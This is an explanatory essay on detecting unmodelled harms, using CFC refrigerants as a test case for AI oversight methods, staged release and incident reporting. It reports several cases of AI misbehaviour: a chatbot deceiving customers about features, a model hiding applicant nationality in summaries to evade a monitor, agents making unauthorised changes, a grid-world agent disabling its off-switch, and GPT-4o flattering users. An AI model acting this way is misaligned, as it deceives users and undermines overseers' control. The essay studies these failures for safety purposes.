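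Surprisingly, these other goals can be random. Turner and his colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, usually with 30 randomly generated goals. An ordinary learner did damage in three worlds, and the form of relative reachability they tested failed in two. The best version of their method succeeded in all five. In one world, five random goals were enough. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that a single learned goal worked in more complex environments.

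Random goals might seem ideal for unmodelled pathways, since nobody has to name the thing that needs protecting. But the thing still has to be in the model. Suppose the world consists of two quantities, the kitchen air k and the ozone layer z, and each goal values them with weights wᵢ and vᵢ, so that Qᵢ = wᵢk + vᵢz. If an action changes them by Δk and Δz, the penalty is

(λ/N) · Σ |wᵢΔk + vᵢΔz|

The AI compares the CFC with sulphur dioxide, a poisonous refrigerant of the time. Each earns a reward of 10. Leaks of sulphur dioxide lower k by 20, and the CFC lowers z by 40. There are two goals, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, and λ is 1. In the 1930 model, v₁ and v₂ are zero. In the last two rows of the table, the model includes ozone, with v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.5.

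| | Sulphur dioxide | CFC | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty without ozone in the model | ½ × (20 + 10) = 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | −5 | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty with ozone in the model | ½ × (20 + 10) = 15 | ½ × (40 + 20) = 30 | 0 |
| Score | −5 | −20 | 0 |

The penalty on the CFC is zero if the model leaves out ozone, however much ozone the CFC destroys. Raising λ leaves that penalty at zero but increases the penalty on sulphur dioxide, whose harm is already known, so the CFC looks better by comparison.

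In the grid worlds, the program practised for 6,000 episodes, so it could learn about harms by causing them. An AI can't learn about ozone damage that way, because there is only one ozone layer. Delayed effects are a problem even in the grid worlds. In one of them, the program can disable its off-switch two steps before it would be shut down. Comparing a single step gives a penalty of 1 for this, but the full effect is worth 250 at the experiment's discount rate. Turner and his colleagues fixed this by looking nine steps ahead. If a step were a year, the AI in the refrigerant test would look ahead only to 1939, decades before the threat to the ozone layer was discovered.

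A penalty could catch the CFC without any knowledge of ozone if the model tracked the gas and included a chemist's guess that it would last a long time. "Air without CFCs" would then become unreachable for generations, so the penalty would be positive. Setting the size of the penalty would be difficult. The overseer would have to weigh a trace of an apparently harmless gas against people being poisoned in their kitchens, and a λ large enough to block the CFC would also block many durable products that do no damage.

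### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents built on language models usually lack a neat list of states. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for these agents' side effects during evaluation rather than training.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind, in which 11 models were given 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed the changes the user had authorised for each task, and a program compared this list with the log of the agent's actions. The agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs but made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. For instance, an agent might answer a customer's email as asked and also comment on a linked internal ticket. The rate of unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. It was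 highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question first. Newer models may do better.

The test measures whether an agent stays within its authority, and the researchers say it does not measure harm. An AI assigned to propose a refrigerant would get a perfect score if it proposed a CFC and did nothing else.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether an agent's actions can be undone. For each tool the agent can use, a person first writes down which other action reverses it and what is lost, such as a cancellation fee. The program scores each step from 0 to 1, takes the lowest score as the score for the whole plan, and blocks plans below 0.80. In tests of six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and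 business. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but one lost 0.24 on the shop tasks. The check may prevent serious mistakes that task reward does not capture, but it also blocks a good deal of useful work.

This method is more likely to work for the refrigerant, because nobody can recover a gas that has leaked into the air, and the list could mark such releases as irreversible. Chimney smoke can't be recovered either, so the list would also need to include how long each gas stays in the air.

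Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation more directly. Several weaker models score each proposed action and a cautious default action. The sum of the differences replaces the differences in Qᵢ. After each decision, the system observes whether harm occurred and adjusts the weight of the penalty:

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α)

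The loss is 1 if harm occurred and 0 otherwise, α is the rate of harm the user will tolerate, and η sets the speed of adjustment. Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security hole in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the solutions, each seeing only four other files from the project. Always taking the most thorough solution would have let through a security hole in 55% of cases. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 5.0%. The share of problems solved also fell, from 29% to 14.3%, only slightly more than the 12% solved by always choosing the cautious default.

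The small models could do this because they could recognize a security hole. Ten reviewers with only the scientific knowledge of 1930 would probably rate the CFC about as harmless as doing nothing, so the penalty would be close to zero. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that more review can make up for reviewers' occasional mistakes but not for a lack of understanding.

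The system might still learn from the damage once it appears. Overman and Bayati prove that late feedback weakens their guarantee only for a time. If harm is discovered D decisions late, their upper limit on the average loss after n decisions rises by D/n. For this increase to fall to 0.05, n must be 20 times D. With a delay of 55 years, as from 1930 to the discovery of the ozone hole, the system would need 1,100 years. Making more decisions each year would not shorten this, because D would grow in proportion. Overman and Bayati add that the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average.

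### Feedback after a simulated future

When people rate an AI's advice immediately, training rewards advice that sounds good at the time. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead let evaluators see a simulated outcome before rating the advice, a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS).

In the main experiment, a chatbot advises customers in a shop. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer cannot. A language model plays the customer, asking questions and deciding what to buy. Another language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the new television has the resolution the customer needed. The evaluator rates the conversation only after this simulation, and the researchers train the chatbot on these ratings.

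They scored each purchase from −1, for a product that failed the customer's requirement, to 1, for the cheapest one that met it. After training on immediate ratings, a small model, Llama-2-7b, averaged −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked, and its simulated customers were very satisfied with it. After training with hindsight, it averaged 0.18. In a study with 200 people and a slightly newer model, the two chatbots got similar ratings at first, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once people learned what they had bought, the regret rate was 64% for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the one trained with hindsight.

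The simulator does not have to be very accurate. The average was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own model, rather than a much larger one, simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's errors do limited damage because they do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading anyone. The method addresses deception well, but it does not supply facts the simulator lacks.

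The simulated shop sells refrigerators, each described by eight features, including its capacity, its noise level and whether it makes ice. None of the features concerns the refrigerant, so the simulation can represent a customer's regret over buying a noisy refrigerator but not any damage a refrigerator does outside the kitchen.

A simulator would need to include much of what scientists learned between 1930 and the 1980s to predict the CFC's harm: how long the gas stays in the air, how sunlight breaks it down in the stratosphere, how chlorine affects ozone, and how more ultraviolet light affects people. It would also have to simulate millions of refrigerators, since one does no measurable harm, and the evaluator would have to consider the interests of people who never bought one. A simulator built from the science of 1930 would show refrigerators keeping food cold for decades without poisoning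 families, and the evaluator would give the proposal the highest rating.

The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues show that stopping it after N steps leaves undecided at most a fraction γᴺ⁺¹ of the total possible difference in value, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is a year and γ is 0.95, that limit is 57% for a 10-year simulation and 6% for a 55-year simulation.

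The method helps more if the AI knows the mechanism. Because the AI can act as the simulator, the simulated future might include the ozone loss even if the AI's proposal did not mention it. But somebody would probably have to ask for a simulation of the atmosphere as well as the kitchen.

### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach and keep real outcomes away from the AI's training. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all later steps, so an early step can pay off by setting up a trick that the overseer does not understand. Under their method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", each step earns only

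immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what follows. The AI can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, the model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then bad programs that passed them. With MONA, it received less of the measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data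 so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hint at nationality by making the summary sound more or less favourable, which the monitor did not catch.

Both failures need two steps that work together. MONA would similarly remove the incentive for a 1930 AI to help design weak toxicity tests and later propose a gas that passes them. But an AI that honestly proposes CFCs takes only one step. MONA limits the AI to plans that the overseer expects to be good, which in 1930 include using CFCs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that errors within a single step remain, and advise making each step small enough to judge.

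MONA could even do harm if the AI knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer but its overseer didn't. The AI might propose an old refrigerant in a sealed unit outside the house, at twice the price. An overseer who saw only the price would prefer the CFC, and training would make proposals like the AI's rarer. The AI could explain its reason, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an AI argue for its actions can help it win approval for bad ones. They accept that MONA can discourage good actions whose value overseers don't recognize, and compare this to losing Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until it proved brilliant.

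Farquhar and colleagues suggest having a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, give the approval instead of a lone overseer. A research team might include someone who studies the upper atmosphere. A market would be less useful here, because traders forecast only the outcome they are betting on. A market in refrigerator sales would have correctly forecast a success without revealing any effect on ozone.

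Farquhar and colleagues also object to feedback based on outcomes, as in RLHS. When they based approval on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the AI again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. This result is a good reason to be careful with hindsight feedback when an AI might game the outcome. In the refrigerant test, both approaches miss the ozone loss, because the overseer doesn't foresee it and the simulated future doesn't include it.

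### Asking another AI

An overseer can also have an AI model *critique* a proposal by listing its faults. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people who read a model's critiques of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws in it. Their measurements also suggested that large models leave relevant knowledge out of their critiques.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Software marked the debaters' genuine quotations. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of language-model judges from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year.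 Debate clearly helped more than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

How well the method works also depends on how far the AI is ahead of its overseer. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this gap in Elo points, as chess players do. They estimated that an overseer 400 points behind would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only about 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code.

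*Eliciting latent knowledge* means getting an AI to report what it knows when its answers do not show it. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem in 2021, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. If people train the AI on answers that look right to them, it may learn to report what the camera shows, even if it can tell that the diamond is gone. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers when a question contained the name Bob. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity closed 89% of the gap between the false answers and truthful ones, and 75% on harder questions than it was trained on. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. Auditors could often recover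 the secret by writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue.

These results provide little evidence about harms the AI does not know about. A probe cannot detect knowledge the AI lacks, and a critic that knew only the chemistry of 1930 would list fire, poisoning and corrosion as risks. It might usefully add that nobody had studied where the gas goes, but it could say the same about most new chemicals.

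If *the AI does know the mechanism*, what the overseer asks matters. A classifier like Mallen's judges particular statements, so someone must first write "this gas will thin the ozone layer". An overseer in 1930 would not think of that, but could ask what will happen to the gas over the hundred years after it leaks. That question requires no knowledge of ozone and leads the AI to consider where the gas goes after it leaves the kitchen.

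Suppose the AI then gives a true warning. Can the overseer verify it? In Khan's experiment the judges could trust the quotations, but in 1930 there is no book about chlorine and the ozone layer to quote from. The overseer can, however, split the warning into smaller claims:

- The gas does not react in ordinary air or dissolve in rain. Any chemist could test this in a flask.
- Short-wave ultraviolet light breaks it up and releases chlorine. A good laboratory with a suitable lamp could probably have shown this.
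- Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up. This too was probably within reach of a laboratory.
- The gas will collect high in the air in amounts large enough to matter. Nobody could measure this before Lovelock's detector, so the overseer would have to rely on a calculation.

A warning that passes the first three checks deserves far more weight than one the overseer has no way to test. A critic could therefore probably help most by making each claim easy to test. A dishonest critic can instead build an argument so long that nobody finds the faulty step. Overman and Bayati cite theoretical work from 2025 on when debate still works despite such arguments.

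False alarms make it more important to verify an AI's warnings. In a hypothetical example, an AI reviews 100 new products, two of which will do serious hidden harm. It warns about both and about 20 harmless ones, so only 2 of its 22 warnings (9%) are right. An overseer who cannot test the warnings has to reject 20 harmless products or learn to ignore the AI. If simple checks remove 18 of the 20 false alarms and keep both correct warnings, half of the remaining warnings are right.

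### Hazard analysis

Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries have long used structured reviews to find hazards before an accident. One of these, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem and has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw the system as a set of control loops, each with a controller that acts on a process and receives feedback from it. They then ask how each control action could be dangerous, for instance if it comes too late or stops too soon. Finally, they identify possible causes, such as a faulty sensor or a controller with an incorrect model of the process.

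In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted STPA to systems that contain AI. They wrote prompts about the ways AI can fail in each part of a control loop and demonstrated them on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The demonstration does not measure how many hazards STPA finds that other reviews miss. So far their work covers only a simple loop, without several AI agents or an AI that modifies itself, and it does not address whether anyone should deploy a more capable system.

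Their point that a system can cause a loss even when every part works as intended fits CFCs well. In the refrigerant test, the refrigerators keep food cold, the factory makes pure gas and the inspectors enforce the fire rules.

The first step is the weak one, because the rest of the analysis follows from the list of harms it produces. Analysts in 1930 would list fires, burst pipes and poisoned families. They would do better with a broader entry, such as "harm to people who do not own the product". Drawing the control loop would then show that the company hears about leaks that make its customers ill, but that nobody measures or reports what happens to the gas afterwards. Analysts could find this gap without knowing about ozone.

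The diagram would not justify refusing the gas, since it would fit soap or paint equally well. It could justify measuring how much of the gas was in the air, but no instrument could yet do that. Control depends on a known system and enough feedback, as Manheim and Homewood point out, and the overseer in 1930 had neither.

### Knowledge outside the review

Sometimes a specialist knows the mechanism but is not involved in the review, as with the petrol additive MTBE. Critique is most promising in these cases, because an AI that has read the specialist's work can cite it, and the overseer can then check the publication or contact the author. This resembles the experiment in which debaters quoted from a text the judge could not read.

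An AI that searched the literature could hardly have identified the harm from CFCs much sooner, because the necessary findings were all available only in 1973, and Molina and Rowland connected them within a year.

The table gives the likely result of each method in the refrigerant test. In the last column, the AI has not read the specialist's work except where noted.

| Method | Nobody knows the mechanism | Only the AI knows it | A specialist outside the review knows it |
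|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect penalties | Miss it, unless the model tracks how long the gas lasts | Work if the AI's model supplies the Qᵢ | Work only if someone adds ozone to the model |
| Check of authorised changes | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Check for irreversible actions | Blocks it if the list covers lasting gases, along with many harmless products | The same, unless the AI helps write the list | Can single out CFCs if the specialist helps write the list |
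| Panel of weaker AI overseers | Misses it | Misses it, unless the AI tells the panel | Works if a panel member has read the specialist's work |
| RLHS | Misses it | May reveal it if the AI simulates the atmosphere | Works only if someone adds the mechanism to the simulator |
| MONA | Approves the CFC | Approves the CFC, and may discourage safer proposals | Works if the overseer gives the approval to a team that includes the specialist |
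| Critique and debate | Produce general doubts at best | Can produce a true warning, which the overseer can partly check | Work well if the AI has read the specialist's work |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Finds nothing | May reveal it if someone asks the right question | Finds nothing, unless the AI has read the specialist's work |
| STPA | Shows that nobody tracks the leaked gas | The same, unless the analysts consult the AI | Works if the analysts invite the specialist |

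## Releasing in stages and watching for unpredicted effects

None of the methods in the refrigerant test reliably finds a pathway that nobody knows about, but an overseer can still limit how far a product spreads before its harm shows up. In a staged release, a company expands use in steps and takes each step only if the previous results were acceptable. How much this helps depends on how fast use grows and how long people take to notice the harm.

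### What a lag costs when use is growing

If use grows at a constant rate g, then over a lag of L years it multiplies by

exp(gL)

If use doubles every ten years (g is about 0.069), it rises eightfold over a 30-year lag. The same rise takes three years if use doubles every year (g is about 0.69), so even a short lag can allow a large increase in use when a product spreads fast enough.

The slower product does more harm along the way, though, because people use it for longer. Starting from N₀ users, total use during the lag is

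(N₀/g) · [exp(gL) − 1]

With 1,000 users at the start, that comes to about 101,000 user-years for the slow product and 10,100 for the fast one.

Halving either the growth rate or the lag turns the eightfold rise in use into a 2.8-fold rise. But detecting harm a year earlier reduces final use much more when growth is fast. The reduction is half if use doubles every year, but only 7% if use doubles every ten years.

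Slower release helps most when a harm's latency determines how long it takes to detect. Suppose a product causes a cancer whose first cases appear ten years after launch. If the number of users starts at 1,000 and doubles every year, total use by then will be almost 1.5 million user-years. If it doubles every two years, the total will be about 89,000, less than a sixteenth as much.

Releasing in stages helps less when a harm appears immediately but is rare, because cases accumulate more slowly too. The table assumes that someone notices the harm after 100,000 user-years and that limiting the product takes another two years.

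| | Use doubles every year | Use doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Years until detection | 6.1 | 10.3 |
| User-years before detection | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users at detection | 70,000 | 36,000 |
| User-years between detection and the limit | 304,000 | 103,000 |

Here the slower release does not reduce the harm done before detection. It reduces the harm done afterwards, because fewer people are using the product while officials decide what to do. Better records would help at either speed by reducing the 100,000 user-years needed for detection.

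No product grows exponentially for ever, so these formulas apply only until the market starts to fill up.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem now named after him. As Liu (2026) summarises it in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a technology is easiest to shape before people fully know its consequences, and by the time the effects are visible, so much depends on it that it is hard to control.

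Bangladesh's tube wells show both halves of the dilemma. In the early 1970s, the government and its partners could have changed the depth of new wells fairly cheaply, but nobody there knew about the arsenic. By the time they found out, nearly the whole population was drinking from wells.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to choose technologies that are easy to correct and to keep alternatives available, so that a mistake does less damage by the time it is discovered. Staged release follows the same reasoning, since it is meant to show some of a technology's effects while the technology is still easy to change. It can't do that for harms that appear only at large scale, such as ozone loss.

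### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments. It offers drugs applied to the skin, not pills, and does not treat severe acne.

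The table follows the company's plan as ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports it.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician checks every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of cases, plus every reported side effect | None given |

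Accounts of the third stage differ slightly. ABC News reports a monthly review of a 10% sample, while ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

If none of the first 500 patients is harmed, the rule of three puts the risk below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. A risk of 0.6% would still mean 600 injuries among 100,000 patients. A reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. The agreement target is also looser than it sounds, because 95 matching decisions out of 100 are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 89% to 98%.

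A larger pilot would fix those problems, but a pilot of any size would miss some other harms. The AI and the physicians learned from much the same medical knowledge, so their agreement is weak evidence about effects that medicine has not discovered. In 1958 a panel of German doctors would probably have approved most prescriptions for thalidomide. The first two stages together may also last only 12 weeks, which is too short for most delayed effects to appear.

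The rule about serious adverse events has a less obvious weakness. Suppose that 1% of adults go to hospital in any three months. Then about five of the 500 patients will do so even if the treatment is harmless. The pilot can continue only if somebody decides that those five cases were unrelated to the prescriptions, and a person who knows of no way an acne cream could put someone in hospital will naturally decide that. The dismissed cases could therefore include harm caused through an unmodelled pathway.

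Some effects would not show up in the patients' acne records. If the treatments include antibiotics, as is common for acne, heavy use could encourage resistant bacteria that infect other people. A patient who skips the dermatologist also misses the chance that the doctor will notice a suspicious mole on their back. But many of these patients might never have seen a dermatologist anyway. The pilot has no comparison group to show which effect is larger.

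Acne is nevertheless a sensible place to start, because the treatments are old and their risks are low. Utah has also widened the AI's tasks in steps. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes an earlier programme in which an AI only renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written. In a similar pilot, which the department also describes, clinicians review the first 250 requests and the AI may not change a dose.

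The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for the acne pilot, requires Nolla Health to monitor "both identified and potential risks". It also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm caused by the AI's output. The liability rule may do more about unknown harms than the monitoring rule, because it gives the company a financial reason to look for them. The contract relaxes only state law. In an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology, law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the federal Food and Drug Administration.

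### A wait of 60 to 90 days between models

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a kind of staged release for the most advanced models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law with this aim. One provision would make companies wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models, and a government agency could extend the wait. This is meant to prevent a chain in which each AI builds its successor and no human understands what is happening.

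The wait applies to AI research, so a company could still sell the new model to the public during it. A million customers would be a large enough group to reveal rare harms. If none of them suffered a particular harm, the risk of it would be below about three in a million, provided that people would recognise a case. Faults that appear quickly and look strange would be noticed well within 90 days.

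The industrial harms would not have shown up within 90 days. The shortest detection lag among the dated cases is a year, for rofecoxib, and even that depended on a large trial. Thalidomide acts fast by comparison, but a woman who took it early in pregnancy would not have given birth within 90 days. Amodei's wait has a different purpose, however. If the worry is that a model will sabotage or misdirect research, investigators can do a good deal in 90 days by setting it test tasks and examining its work, whereas they cannot make a tumour or a build-up of gas develop sooner.

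The wait would also slow AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates the delay using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. If companies applied a 60 to 90 day wait to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would come about 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Lifland expects it to delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively, if it continues. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, so they are rough estimates.

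If AI use doubles every year, then by the growth formula a four-month delay reduces use at any later date by about a fifth, which is a modest gain against a harm with a latency of decades. Lifland welcomes the delay but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

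### Watching without a hypothesis

People can detect a harm during a release stage only if they measure something the harm changes. If the harm comes through a pathway nobody modelled, they can't know in advance what that will be, so they have to do some monitoring without suspecting a particular harm.

*Long measurement series*, such as the ozone readings at Halley, are the best-tested method. A series has to begin before the harm does, so funders must pay for years of results that seem uninteresting.

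A staged release could let researchers compare places as well as track changes over time. Suppose a state allows an AI service in half of its counties, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Researchers can then compare anything the counties already record, such as hospital admissions or dead fish, including outcomes that nobody listed beforehand. Frank and Sudarshan had to piece together a similar comparison from maps, long after the vultures had died. With only a few dozen counties, researchers would detect only fairly large effects, and the method fails for anything that spreads across borders, as CFCs did.

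*Archived samples* let researchers test old material for substances that nobody was looking for when it was collected. In 1999 Daiva Meironyté and colleagues tested Swedish breast milk that scientists had collected and stored since 1972 for other purposes. They found that the level of certain flame retardants had been doubling about every five years.

For AI systems, the equivalent would be old versions of a model and logs of what it did. If doctors in 2035 suspected a solvent, investigators could check whether a model had recommended it and to whom. Such logs put privacy at risk. The Utah contract addresses this risk by letting the company share patients' data with approved auditors, but requiring it to remove patients' identities first if the data are for outside validation.

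Automated literature searches could shorten the wait between the first report of a harm and someone with authority reading it. For drug reactions, that wait has typically been nine or ten years. Software that scanned every new medical report might also have linked the 1983 case of arsenic poisoning in West Bengal to the wells being drilled across the border in Bangladesh.

A search can also combine findings from separate papers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described what fish oil does to blood, while others described the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Almost nobody had cited both groups. He suggested that fish oil might help these patients, and a later trial supported him. But a search can only use what has already been written down, so it could not have found the cause of the vultures' deaths before somebody tested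 a dead vulture for diclofenac. A search broad enough to catch surprises will also produce many false leads.

### Incident reports and their deadlines

Reporting rules require companies to pass on what they notice. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the authorities. "Serious" covers death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, even if the AI caused the harm only indirectly. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

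The EU amended the act in July 2026. According to Liu, the main rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products like machinery. These rules also define which systems are high-risk, so the duty to report will probably apply to few companies before those dates.

The 15 days for reporting an incident start only once the provider connects it with its AI. Much of the work of discovery is over by then, so the deadline can't be compared directly with a detection lag of 24 years. Amodei's proposed law has the same gap, because it would make companies disclose serious incidents "attributed to that model". Similar rules in the 1990s would not have led diclofenac's makers to report vulture deaths, because no one had yet connected the deaths with the drug.

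The rules would do more against concealment. A deadline with serious penalties might have made DuPont report the PFOA it had found in tap water. To help with unknown routes as well, a reporting system would have to accept reports from people who notice something odd they can't explain.

### Indicators of governance lag

Liu proposes measuring how far institutions have fallen behind embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that combine AI with physical action. Most of the proposed indicators concern jobs.

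| Type of lag | What the indicators measure |
|---|---|
| Observational | How often companies report, how late the reports are, and what share of deployments they cover |
| Institutional | The time from a verified signal to a regulatory review, retraining or another real response |
| Distributive | The time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment to help for the people affected |

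The institutional lag ends with a new obligation or a funded programme, not with public statements or consultations. The rule for dating control is similar in that it also ignores announcements. But Liu starts measuring the lag only when someone has verified the signal. For leaded petrol, that would leave out most of the decades after 1924, when people had warned of the harm but nobody had measured it.

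The share of deployments that reports cover is the most useful of these figures for hidden harms, because a government that responds quickly to everything it sees may still see very little. In Liu's example, robots take over moving goods in a warehouse while people continue to pick and pack them. Employment statistics show no change because everyone still has the same job, although their hours and tasks may have changed a great deal.

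Liu suggests thresholds that trigger a review. For illustration, one might apply when the robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. Companies could manipulate the figures they have to report, so Liu wants outside checks. A threshold also works only for outcomes that someone already measures, as a government might with pollution or hospital admissions.

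### Taking back a model and its effects

Software that runs on a company's own computers is unusually easy to withdraw. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users and encouraged some of them in dangerous ideas. People began complaining almost at once. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the evening of 27 April, began restoring the previous version the next day, and finished about 24 hours later, four days after the release.

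The failure happened even though OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured flattery, and the results it did have looked good. A small first stage gives little protection if the company judges it by user approval and users like the behaviour that causes the harm.

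Users can also resist a product's withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched a successor. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers. Collingridge's dilemma thus applies even to a product that a company can switch off centrally. It applies more strongly to models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall all the copies.

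Restoring the old version of GPT-4o did not undo decisions people had made on the new version's advice. Physical effects are even harder to undo. Suppose that in those four days an AI had persuaded a water company to line 1,000 kilometres of pipe with a material that slowly releases poison. The developer could correct the AI overnight, but the company would keep laying the pipe until someone told it to stop, and the lining already underground would keep releasing poison. How long the poison lasted in the water or soil would depend on its chemistry.

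A staged release of an AI that affects the physical world needs limits on what the AI causes people to build or emit, as well as on how many people use it, because a model with only ten customers can still do lasting damage if one of them makes refrigerants.

### Whether to wait for evidence

All these measures take money or time, and people disagree about how much evidence is needed before adopting them. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen coauthors wrote that year that a "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence for the risks.

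Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is lopsided, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Harms that are easy to measure also attract more study than subtle ones, and unprecedented harms have produced no data. As an example of false comfort, they cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, so the record was not strong evidence of safety.

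Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what a developer may do, from *process* rules, which govern how the developer goes about it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports on effects after release, and protection for whistleblowers. They compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States in February 2025 and found that only the EU fully required reports on effects after release.

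So the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, since Bommasani's group asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies and also supported incident reporting and monitoring. On process rules, the industrial cases support Casper and colleagues. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol asked for more research but could not make anyone do it, and companies kept what they knew about PFAS in their files for years. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers often advise firms not to write dangers down, in case the documents turn up in court, so voluntary disclosure will miss some important information. But even full disclosure of Du Pont's papers on CFCs in 1935 would have revealed nothing about ozone, because documents can reveal only what somebody in the company has seen or suspected.

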